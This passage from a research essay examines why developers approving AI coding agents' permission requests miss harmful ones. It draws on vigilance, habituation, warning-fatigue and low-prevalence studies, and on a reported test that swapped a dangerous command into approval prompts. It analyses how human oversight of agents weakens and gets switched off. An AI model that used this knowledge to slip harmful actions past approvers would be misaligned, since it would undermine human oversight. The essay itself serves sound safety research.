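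A request's meaning also depends on the requests around it. Once a developer has allowed an agent to download a package, a request to install it looks like the natural next step, so she may be less suspicious of it than if it had come first. Some harms are spread over several requests that each look harmless, and even an attentive approver may miss them.

The button that permanently allows a kind of action changes the task most, because it removes later requests. Suppose an agent would have sent 1,000 requests, two of them harmful, and the developer permanently allows a common kind that accounts for 700 of the requests, including one of the harmful ones. She now reviews 300 requests, one of them harmful. She should perform better on these because there are fewer to review and a larger share of them is harmful. But even if she judges all 300 correctly, she can stop only one of the two harmful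 actions.

Unlike participants in a vigilance experiment, who can't turn off the signals, people who use agents can turn off approval requests, and this seems to matter in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to act without asking. These users had no requests to answer, so they did not miss a signal.

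### Weeks of work, with no end to the watch

Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour away from the clock. Developers go to lunch, sit in meetings and sleep, so a decline caused by time on watch should reset several times a day. But 33.6% of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about requests over time. A change that lasts for months despite regular breaks isn't a vigilance decrement in Mackworth's sense.

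People's expectations do carry over from one session to another. In several experiments reviewed in a National Academies Press publication, people who had practised with frequent signals detected more of them in later tests than people who had practised with rare ones, whatever the rate in the test. An approver who sees only harmless requests in her first weeks may expect them in every later session, however well rested she is. This is closer to habituation and the tendency to miss rare events than to fatigue.

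Some designers nevertheless treat approval as drawing on a limited daily supply of attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks for approval five times a day with one that asks 500 times, and assumes that the second will tire its reviewer until she approves requests without reading them. The assumption is plausible, but the results come from a model of the reviewer, not from tests on people. A break after every 50 requests should help a good deal if fatigue is the cause, but should make little difference if she has learned to expect harmless requests. In that case, a few test requests with known answers might help more.

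Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing could reduce or even eliminate the vigilance decrement. Approvers seldom hear about the harms they have allowed, but they do hear about wrong refusals, because the agent stops or reports that it can't continue. An approver who learns only from the errors she sees will therefore learn to refuse less, even if the harms she misses are much worse than her wrong refusals.

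She also has a reason to approve requests, because she wants her program to build, whereas Mackworth's participants gained nothing by failing to report a skip. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from its output being approved, because that gives them an incentive not to intervene. This incentive should lower the catch rate from the first request onwards, even if the developer is not bored. A simple test would be to show the same requests to the developer who set the task and to a colleague with equal knowledge and no deadline.

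### Screening bags, answering alarms and supervising drones

Airport screening is in some ways closer to approving requests than Mackworth's clock is. Each bag needs a decision, the screener can stop the belt to look again, and recognising a weapon from an odd angle takes training. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2013 that newly trained American screeners missed more threats when threats were rare, so training alone doesn't prevent that problem. But unlike a person approving an agent's requests, a screener has no stake in what is inside the bag and can see most of what they need to know in the X-ray image. A traveller who loses a knife at one checkpoint also doesn't usually send it through again in another form.

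People who respond to alarms, like approvers, have other work to return to, and research on them offers some support for asking too often. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that an alerting system with four false alarms for every missed event improved both people's accuracy and their performance on a second task, and concluded that systems prone to missing events were more harmful. An agent that asks before nearly every action misses few dangerous ones, but it may send hundreds of harmless requests for each harmful one. The result supports keeping enough requests that dangerous actions don't go through without approval, but it can't justify a ratio that high.

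Supervising several drones is probably the closest match to a developer supervising several agents. Each drone works by itself until it needs attention, and the operator's decision affects what it does next. The operator also wants the mission to succeed. If each drone can run for six minutes between decisions that take one minute, it needs one minute of attention in every seven, so one person can in theory supervise seven drones. If she also needs a minute to recall what each drone was doing, it needs two minutes in every eight, and she can supervise only four.

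In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell estimated how many drones one person could control. Their estimate fell by as much as two thirds once they included the time that drones spent waiting for the operator, and most of that delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system where people stepped in only for exceptions, the estimate fell by about a third. Keeping track may be harder for developers using AI agents, because an agent can start sub-agents that the developer barely sees. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said it was impossible to perceive what these sub-agents were doing.

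Unlike a drone, which keeps flying while its operator is busy elsewhere, an agent waits until its request is answered. Giving one person too many agents should therefore cause long waits before it causes missed harms. The person would miss harms only if they approved requests to clear the backlog.

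## How a long run of harmless requests teaches people to approve

An approver who supervises one agent, with no distractions or other work, still sees hundreds of harmless requests for every harmful one. That experience alone could teach her to approve without checking. She may stop reacting to a prompt that always looks the same (habituation). Because harm is so rare, she may also need stronger evidence of it before she rejects a request (a higher response criterion). Or she may conclude from the requests she has seen that the agent is safer than it is. If these kinds of learning are strong enough, continuous partial attention explains much less of her complacency.

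### Warnings that are usually false alarms

The best field evidence on how people answer security prompts comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted responses to 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013. Some warned that a site would install malicious software or trick people into giving away passwords (phishing). Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity. That can mean someone is intercepting the connection, but often the owner has just misconfigured the site. The table shows how often people clicked through to the site anyway.

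| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People were doing something else when they saw each of these warnings, as approvers are, so interruption alone can't explain why their responses differed. Most people heeded warnings about malicious software and phishing, which were almost always correct, but Chrome users ignored most SSL warnings, which were often false alarms. If people respond to a warning according to how often it has turned out to matter, we should expect them to rarely heed a prompt that precedes harm once in a thousand times.

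Repetition may account for part of the gap between the browsers. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who turns back from one site and visits another nine times. She makes the same two decisions in either browser, but her click-through rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. An agent's repeated requests to approve a command the user has already considered raise the approval rate in the same way, even if the user has not become careless.

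Chrome's SSL warnings also stated what was wrong, and people clicked through the commonest kind most often and fastest.

| Problem | Share of Chrome's SSL warnings | Clicked through | Time within which about half of them clicked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unknown issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

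Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue. It may also reflect what people knew about the sites, since a site whose certificate has an unknown issuer triggers the warning every time, while an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that used to work. Extra clicks seemed to make little difference. About 85% of the Firefox users who reached the last confirmation box went ahead, which suggests that people decide once and then click through the remaining steps. Asking "are you sure?" after an approval would probably catch few mistakes.

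The permission screens on early Android phones were closer to an agent's requests, because they appeared for about 90% of apps and most of those apps were harmless. Each screen listed what the app could do, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, watched 24 people install an app on their own phones. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but did not look, and ten had never noticed that the screen contained any. Three of the ten who knew but did not look said they used to. One participant stopped worrying about apps that asked for her location because so many of them did.

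Those three seem to have habituated. But most of the people who did not look at permissions had never done so, or did not mention having stopped, and looking might not have helped them much. In a survey of 308 Android users by the same researchers, only 3% correctly answered three questions about what permissions allow. The scoring was strict, and about half of the answers were at least partly right, but that level of understanding is still a poor basis for deciding whether to install an app.

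Doctors override computer alerts at rates that resemble those for SSL warnings. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts when prescribing electronically. Many overrides are sensible, because the doctor already knows about the interaction. In 2017, Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians to try to separate the effects of overload from those of habituation. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they got more of them in one visit, and when more of them were repeats for the same patient. Their workload made no difference, which counts against a simple shortage of attention as the explanation. But newly introduced reminders didn't lose their effect over time, so habituation to a particular alert doesn't explain the pattern well either.

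### What repetition does to attention

Laboratory experiments can show habituation more directly, because researchers control how often people see a prompt. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reviews a 2013 experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box in rapid succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by about two thirds. The changed text closely resembles a dangerous command that arrives in the usual approval prompt.

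Habituation starts quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. An approver could therefore begin to pay less attention to an agent's prompts within minutes of installing it, long before she has any real evidence about how safe it is.

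Vance and colleagues followed the process over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for half an hour a day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. The average number of points their eyes settled on per image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. A fall of about a fifth is modest, but these participants had to rate what they saw and had nothing else to look at, two reasons to keep looking that an approver doesn't have.

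Half of the warnings changed their appearance each time, with a new symbol, a red background or a brief animation. These changes slowed the decline in eye fixations but didn't stop it. Within a day, people made about 0.31 fewer fixations with each repetition of an unchanging warning, and about 0.20 fewer with each repetition of a changing one. Over the whole week, the decline was about a fifth slower for the changing warnings.

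In a second experiment, Vance and colleagues showed people permission warnings on their phones for three weeks, averaging fewer than five a day. People still heeded the warnings less and less, so keeping prompts infrequent may not be enough to prevent habituation. Warnings that changed their appearance held up better, and people complied with them 20% more of the time, according to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018).

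People can also habituate to a prompt by seeing similar ones. *The Fog of Warnings* reports experiments in which people who had tuned out ordinary notifications responded less to security warnings that looked similar or worked the same way. A coding agent that uses the same style of prompt for reading a file and deleting a folder makes this more likely. Giving the rarer deletion prompts a distinct look should help people notice them, though they would still have to judge the command.

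### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

Even someone who looks at every prompt may miss the harmful ones because they are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that it affects trained radiologists too. They miss rare targets even though, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a screening image stays in view until the person moves on.

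The effect can be much larger for very rare items. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Those rates of appearance are for individual items, so a player could see many knives and still miss a rare type of explosive. Similarly, an approver who has learned to watch for deletions may miss a command that sends a password to a stranger.

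When targets are rarer, people miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Much of the increase in misses is therefore explained by a higher response criterion, which means that people need more evidence before they report a target. Eye-tracking studies have found that people often never look directly at a rare target, and that they are more likely to dismiss it when they do. Haste also causes some misses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people responded faster when targets were rare, and that they caught many of their own mistakes when given a chance to correct them. An agent could offer the same chance by waiting a few seconds after an approval before it runs the command. But haste can't be the whole explanation, because people still missed rare targets when Wolfe and colleagues later forced them to respond more slowly.

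*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that the low-prevalence effect needs no lapse of attention. Sixty people looked for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in half of the displays for one group and in a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Their minds wandered more when targets were rare, and they missed more targets when their minds wandered. Rarity added little to most of the statistical models once they included mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering accounts for much of the effect but probably not all of it.

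This makes attention part of the explanation again, but not in the way Stone describes. The participants had one task, and their attention drifted because it was dull, so an approver with a single window open would be at risk too. However, the experiment took place online, so Dewis and colleagues could not see what else people were doing, and some of those who were "thinking about something else" may have been reading something in another window.

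### How suspicious an approver should be

When harm is rare, a high criterion can be the right one. In the earlier example, 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Allowing a harmful request loses 500 minutes and refusing a harmless one loses 2, so the first mistake is 250 times as bad as the second. The approver should refuse only if what she sees is at least about four times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one (999 to 1, divided by 250). A request that only just meets this standard is still 99.6% likely to be harmless. A good approver in this example will refuse many more harmless requests than harmful ones.

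If her impressions follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, the best criterion is *c* = ln(4) ÷ *d′*, where *d′* is her sensitivity. The table shows the results if she judges every request by that criterion.

| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Best criterion (*c*) | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Approval rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 2% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 14% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
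| 1.8 | 0.8 | 55% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| 3.2 | 0.4 | 88% | 2.1% | 97.8% |

An approver who can barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones should let nearly all the harmful ones through, because her suspicions are so often wrong that acting on them does more harm than good. The second row comes close to both of the figures that prompted the question, the 97% of requests that Claude Code's users approve and the 13.6% of testers who refused a planted command. The match proves little, since the values assigned to each kind of mistake are invented and the two figures come from different groups of people. But a low catch rate and a high approval rate don't by themselves show that people are inattentive or irrational, because people could be doing about as well as possible with weak evidence.

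Urging such an approver to be more careful would make her refuse more requests, harmful and harmless alike. Raising her sensitivity from 0.9 to 1.8 would quadruple her catch rate, but it would also about double the number of harmless requests she refuses.

### When a request is worth reading

The calculation so far treats judging a request as free. Suppose that reading one properly takes 20 seconds, and that a reader recognises a harmful request with probability *q*. Compared with approving everything unread, reading saves on average

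0.001 × *q* × 500 minutes = 0.5*q* minutes = 30*q* seconds

so it pays only if 30*q* is more than 20, or if *q* is more than two thirds. A developer who would spot nine in ten harmful commands gains 7 seconds per request by reading. One who would spot half of them loses 5 seconds, and she would do better to approve without looking. Ignoring prompts can thus be a reasonable response to prompts that are hard to understand. Felt and colleagues' Android users, most of whom could not say what the permissions meant, had little to gain by reading them.

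In this example, reading a request for more than 30 seconds is never worth the time, even for someone who catches every harmful one. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the barest screen, 39 with the full log and 33 with the stated consequence. The two screens that showed people more helped them catch the most harm, but both took longer than the 30-second limit. With the stated consequence, people caught 75.8% of harmful requests but also refused 14.2% of harmless ones, and those wrong refusals make the screen even harder to justify. At those rates, it would be worth using only if more than about 1 request in 450 were harmful. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, so volunteers had good reason to take their time.

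However, an approver doesn't have to treat all requests alike. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 requests involve deleting, sending or installing something, and that these account for nine tenths of the harm. Reading one of them saves 270*q* seconds on average, which is more than the 20 seconds it takes, even for someone who would recognise only 1 harmful request in 10. Reading one of the other 900 saves only about 3*q* seconds, which is always less than the time it takes. The ideal approver would therefore approve nine requests in ten without reading them. It would be better still if the agent never sent those 900, because approving them achieves nothing useful and helps train her to click without reading.

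If the approver's colleagues do 400 of the 500 minutes of repair work, reading one of the original 1,000 requests saves her only 6*q* seconds of her own time on average. However skilled she is, that is less than the 20 seconds she would spend reading it, so she has no selfish reason to read it.

### Learning the odds from experience

These excuses for not reading depend on the approver knowing how rare harm is. Nobody tells her, so she has to estimate this from the requests she has seen, and people judge rare events badly this way. In 2004 Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev offered people a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the people who read a description of the odds, 36% took the gamble. Others learned about the options by pressing buttons to see sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, before choosing. Of these,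 72% took the gamble.

Part of the reason is that people drew few samples, typically about 15, so many saw the large loss once or not at all. An approver sees far more samples, but the harm she is looking for is also far rarer. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, 82% of people who have answered 200 requests have never received a harmful one, so the agent looks perfectly safe to them. Hertwig and colleagues' experiment did not divide people's attention, and participants could sample for as long as they wanted.

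Two hundred harmless requests in a row are weaker evidence that an agent is safe than they feel. If 1 request in 67 were harmful, about one approver in twenty would still see no harmful ones in 200. Someone who would recognise 80% of harmful requests should stop reading only if fewer than about 1 request in 1,200 is harmful. To be 95% confident of that from her own experience, she would need to see about 3,600 harmless requests in a row and be sure that none of them had done damage she never heard about. An approver who stops reading in her first week may be right about the agent, but she can't have learned that from the requests she has seen.

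Prompts could reduce this kind of error by stating how often similar requests had harmed other users. Approvers would then be more like the people who read the odds than those who sampled them. They might give the rare loss more weight, although a figure such as 1 in 10,000 could also reassure them.

### Planting test requests

Another way to change what people learn is to show them harmful requests more often. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and then telling screeners whether they caught the weapons. An agent could do the same with fake harmful requests that the software would never carry out.

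Laboratory results are less encouraging than the idea suggests. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, so it seems to have made people readier to report a target at least as much as it improved their judgement. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

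Lowering the criterion also makes an approver refuse more harmless requests. Suppose a company plants enough tests that 1 request in 100 looks harmful, and an approver with a sensitivity of 1.8 adjusts fully to that rate. She should then catch 92% of harmful requests instead of 55%, but refuse 35% of harmless ones instead of 5%. With the time losses assumed in the example, the extra catches save about 11 seconds per request and the extra refusals waste about 36. The tests would be worthwhile only if approving a harmful request lost more than 500 minutes, or if they also made her read more carefully, which this calculation leaves out. For an approver who has stopped looking at prompts, more careful reading could be the larger benefit.

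Rewards may be a cheaper way to get approvers to watch for rare harmful requests. In the experiments reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when finding them earned more than finding common ones, although a target's frequency still affected performance more than its reward did. A company could credit approvers for each harmful request they stop, but it would need to plant such requests to do so regularly.

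### How often an agent should ask

If every unnecessary request takes time and teaches people to click, the obvious remedy is to ask less often. In *When Should Users Check?*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a mathematical model for choosing when an agent should stop for confirmation. They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as planning a trip or editing an image. When the result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid every later step.

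The model turns this sequence into an expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the agent will next stop at step *j*. The expected time to finish is then

confirm + P(no error) × *R*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *R*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and *R* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. An algorithm works backwards from the last step and finds, for each starting point, the next stop that keeps the total lowest. Frequent stops waste time on confirmation, while infrequent ones let a single error spoil many later steps.

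Whether a check partway through a task saves time depends strongly on the agent's reliability, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a task has 16 steps, and confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. A check halfway saves the agent from redoing the last eight steps if the error came early, and saves the user from inspecting the first eight if it came late. When the agent gets each step right 91% of the time, the check saves about 48 seconds on average, well over the 10 it takes. At 99% it saves only about 8 seconds, so the user is better off without it. In Zhou and colleagues' full model, too, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step should ask for confirmation only once, at the end.

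They tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 preferred it. Most of the gain came from catching early errors, which reduced the time by about 29%. For late errors, the extra checks made people slightly slower. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to review.

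So people don't mind being asked when asking is useful. In this experiment it nearly always was, because the agent made an error in six of each person's seven tasks. Participants never saw a long run of correct steps, so the results can't show whether they would still check carefully after a month with a better agent. One participant compared the agent to a new employee, whose work she would check closely until they had done the task correctly several times. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model could adapt in the same way, raising its estimate of the agent's reliability after each success and asking less often. An approver who gradually stops reading is also checking less as the successes add up, but without a reliable estimate of how often the agent is right.

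The model also counts only time, and it assumes that the agent can redo whatever it got wrong. Under the model, an agent whose requests are harmful 1 time in 1,000 would be checked only once, after the last step, when the colleague's files would already be gone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose adding factors besides time to the model and requiring confirmation before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Confirmation would protect the files only if the approver still reads the request after almost all the earlier ones were harmless.

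## What measurements of people approving agent actions show

The 13.6% figure, which Anthropic published in August 2026, comes from the largest test of whether approvers still read requests. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

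Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, Claude Code's automated review, on the same commands. The testers caught 143 and auto mode caught 937, or 89%.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that automated review blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. If they had missed commands only because they weren't looking, these rates should have been similar, so some commands were probably harder for both testers and automated review to recognise as dangerous. But difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason for the misses, since testers approved 800 commands that automated review had identified as dangerous. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than automated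 review alone.

At least some testers were reading the requests. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of requests, most of which are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless requests as often, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous request as a harmless one. Their sensitivity would then be about 0.8, and their response criterion about 1.5. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests.

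The testers also had a good reason to approve, because none of their own files were at risk. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and the testers were working in one. If a tester noticed the danger but decided it didn't matter there, the approval still counts as a miss. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

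Anthropic published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on most of its plans, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The programmer Simon Willison was convinced that automated review beats constant approval. But he noted that automated review still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions.

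### How much the decline within a session explains

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Automated review did as well late in a session as it did early.

This decline is steep, but it explains little of the average failure. If all the testers had done as well as the early ones, they would have caught about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and 874 of the 910 misses would have remained. Even among people who had answered 50 requests, we would expect about 83 of every 95 misses to occur early in a session too. A break or a shorter session might therefore restore a catch rate of 17%, but approvers would still miss about 83% of the commands.

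The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* follows the usual picture of approval fatigue. Its reviewer makes no mistakes at first, begins to tire after a set number of requests, and gets worse until they catch only 20% of the dangerous actions. The real testers caught less than 20% even at the start of a session. Turan, who wrote the simulation, acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

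However, even the early testers had probably answered some harmless requests already, because the swap came partway through a session, and habituation can start with the second request. Some may also have used coding agents for months before the study. This earlier experience could explain much of why the rate started as low as 17%, and the decline to 5% measures only the effect of one more session.

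The 5% figure is also less certain than the overall one. If testers in the middle of a session did no better than those at the start, at most about 300 people could have encountered the command after 50 requests, and about 15 of them caught it. The comparison is between different people. If the vendor made the swap at a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 requests would be those who clicked fastest, and they may have been careless from the beginning.

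A change in either sensitivity or criterion could produce the decline. If the false refusal rate was 3% throughout, sensitivity would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2, and late approvers would have refused dangerous commands hardly more often than harmless ones. If sensitivity stayed at 0.9, the criterion must have risen, and the false refusal rate would have dropped to about 0.5%.

### Approvers with nothing else to do

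The study had no group that only reviewed requests, so it can't show how much of the testers' poor initial performance was due to divided attention. A tester who was thinking about code whenever a request arrived would have done badly from the first request, and this constant effect would not appear as a decline. Continuous partial attention could therefore still explain much of the failure.

Other experiments give a rough idea of how well people do when reviewing is their only task. This was the case for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers and for the 113 people in Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan's participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what its user had asked for, such as reading private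 messages. One group had to approve or refuse each action, which was described in plain language.

| | Other work | Harmful requests | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's testers | Coding | 1 per session | 13.6% | Unknown | About 0.8, if 3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, barest screen | None | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | None | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 |
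| Yan, every action | None | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

Undistracted people still let through between 24% and 55% of the harmful requests, which is far too many for a safeguard, but they did much better than the testers. The testers' command was obviously dangerous, while many of Hossain and colleagues' harmful requests looked innocent unless the volunteer connected them with earlier steps. The fairest comparison therefore uses only the requests where the violation was visible in the request itself, and it makes the gap larger. Volunteers caught 33 of 40 of these with the best screen and 30 of 40 with the full log.

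Divided attention may explain part of this gap, but so may several other differences between the groups. The volunteers had good reason to expect harmful requests, and they answered 12 requests in about 20 minutes, too few for much habituation. The researchers had also asked them to judge the requests, whereas the testers thought they were there to code. Even someone with nothing else to do would catch a smaller share of harmful requests if such requests were rare, if the approvals were repetitive, or if they didn't think judging requests was their job.

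Mental effort alone does not seem to make approvers worse. Hossain and colleagues had volunteers rate their workload on a standard questionnaire, where a higher score means more demanding work. The average was 27.3 with the barest screen and 43.0 with the best one, yet people caught far more with the best one. That effort came from studying the request, though, and the effort of writing an email at the same time could make approvers worse.

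Some of what counts as a miss in Yan's experiment depends on personal preference. In the group that judged every action, 88.2% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked it to make but many people would welcome. Only 20.6% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Preference does not explain all of the approvals. Another group first said how they would want the assistant to handle some example actions, then set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions to be made when the assistant asked for approval. Of the requests they then received, 56 were for actions that they had not asked for and had earlier said the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of these. They may have changed their minds when they saw the action in context, or agreed without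 much thought, but they had no email or code to distract them.

### Experiments that change the approver's workload

Testing the first two predictions requires an experiment in which busy and undistracted people judge the same requests from an AI agent. No published experiment seems to have done this, but several come close.

The best comparison comes from aviation. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied automation that proposes actions and waits for the pilot's consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the flight computer was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the computer go ahead, and they did worse under time pressure.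 They were especially poor at noticing when the computer had misapplied an instruction, an error similar to an agent choosing a bad command for a reasonable request.

This supports the first prediction, that approvers catch less when they have less attention to give. It gives much weaker support to the second, because pilots also missed conflicts when time pressure was lower. Time pressure also differs from divided attention because it limits how long a person can look, and approval prompts usually don't have a time limit.

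*Sidekick* (2026) did divide people's attention, by having 30 people do two-digit sums while an agent operating a computer filled in a spreadsheet column with two deliberate errors. Each correct sum earned a point, and a 12-point penalty gave people a reason to watch for the agent's mistakes. The experiment's purpose was to evaluate a tool that helps people multitask, so it doesn't show what happens without the sums.

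In its pilot studies, people overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller and were reluctant to use the agent when it was larger. The sums distracted them in both cases, so how much they noticed depended partly on how much a mistake mattered to them. This fits the idea that busy people still have some spare attention and decide where to direct it. It also suggests that Anthropic's testers, who lost nothing by approving a dangerous command, might have caught more of them if they had had something at stake.

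Supervising an agent can be demanding. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight online tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing eight others. They approved its actions by letting the recording play and objected by skipping. In Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulative websites but also narrowed their attention and added to their cognitive load.

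Yan varied how many requests people had to answer. In one group, a model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the approver, including all seven unrequested actions. If people miss harmful requests because they get too many requests, or because too few of them are harmful, this group should have done better. Instead it blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who judged all 18. But the workload was light even for people who judged all 18, since they spent an average of about eight seconds on each request, or less than two and a half minutes in total. The result is therefore little evidence of how approvers' performance would differ between 50 requests and 500.

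Researchers could test this directly by repeating the study with the paid testers, but having half of them code and the other half only review the same requests. Within each half, they would randomly assign people to see the dangerous command early or late. With about 240 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 23.6%. Anthropic's study had enough people for this.

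### What Claude Code's usage data add

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the refusal rate had more than halved. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have started proposing better actions, and some of the people who used to refuse requests may have switched to automated review.

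Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. If they were too distracted to evaluate anything an agent sent them, they should approve nearly all plans too. They evidently read some of what the agent shows them, which counts against a general lack of attention.

It is not clean evidence, because rejecting a plan often expresses a preference, such as for a smaller change, and a plan gives users more to object to. If users objected to each decision 3% of the time, independently, they would reject 39% of plans that contained about 16 decisions:

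1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

The same level of scrutiny could therefore produce both figures. Timing also matters. A plan usually arrives soon after the user has described the task, while they are still thinking about it, but a single request may arrive when they have moved on to something else. A fairer test would put the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a single request for others.

Many users have turned off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost as much. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched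 off.

The constant interruptions may well motivate these choices, but inattention at the moment of approval doesn't explain them, because writing a rule takes some thought. A developer who can't concentrate on her own work has a reason to get rid of the prompts, even if she would judge each one carefully. In that case, her divided attention leads to more harmful actions, although she never approves one carelessly.

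The rules also affect who still answers requests, because people who dislike prompts can stop them. Those who still get prompts approve 97% of them, even though we might expect this group to be more careful than average. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automated review has since become the default mode on every plan. Later figures will be harder to compare with this one because many of the people who still approve actions by hand will have chosen to.

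### Harm in real sessions

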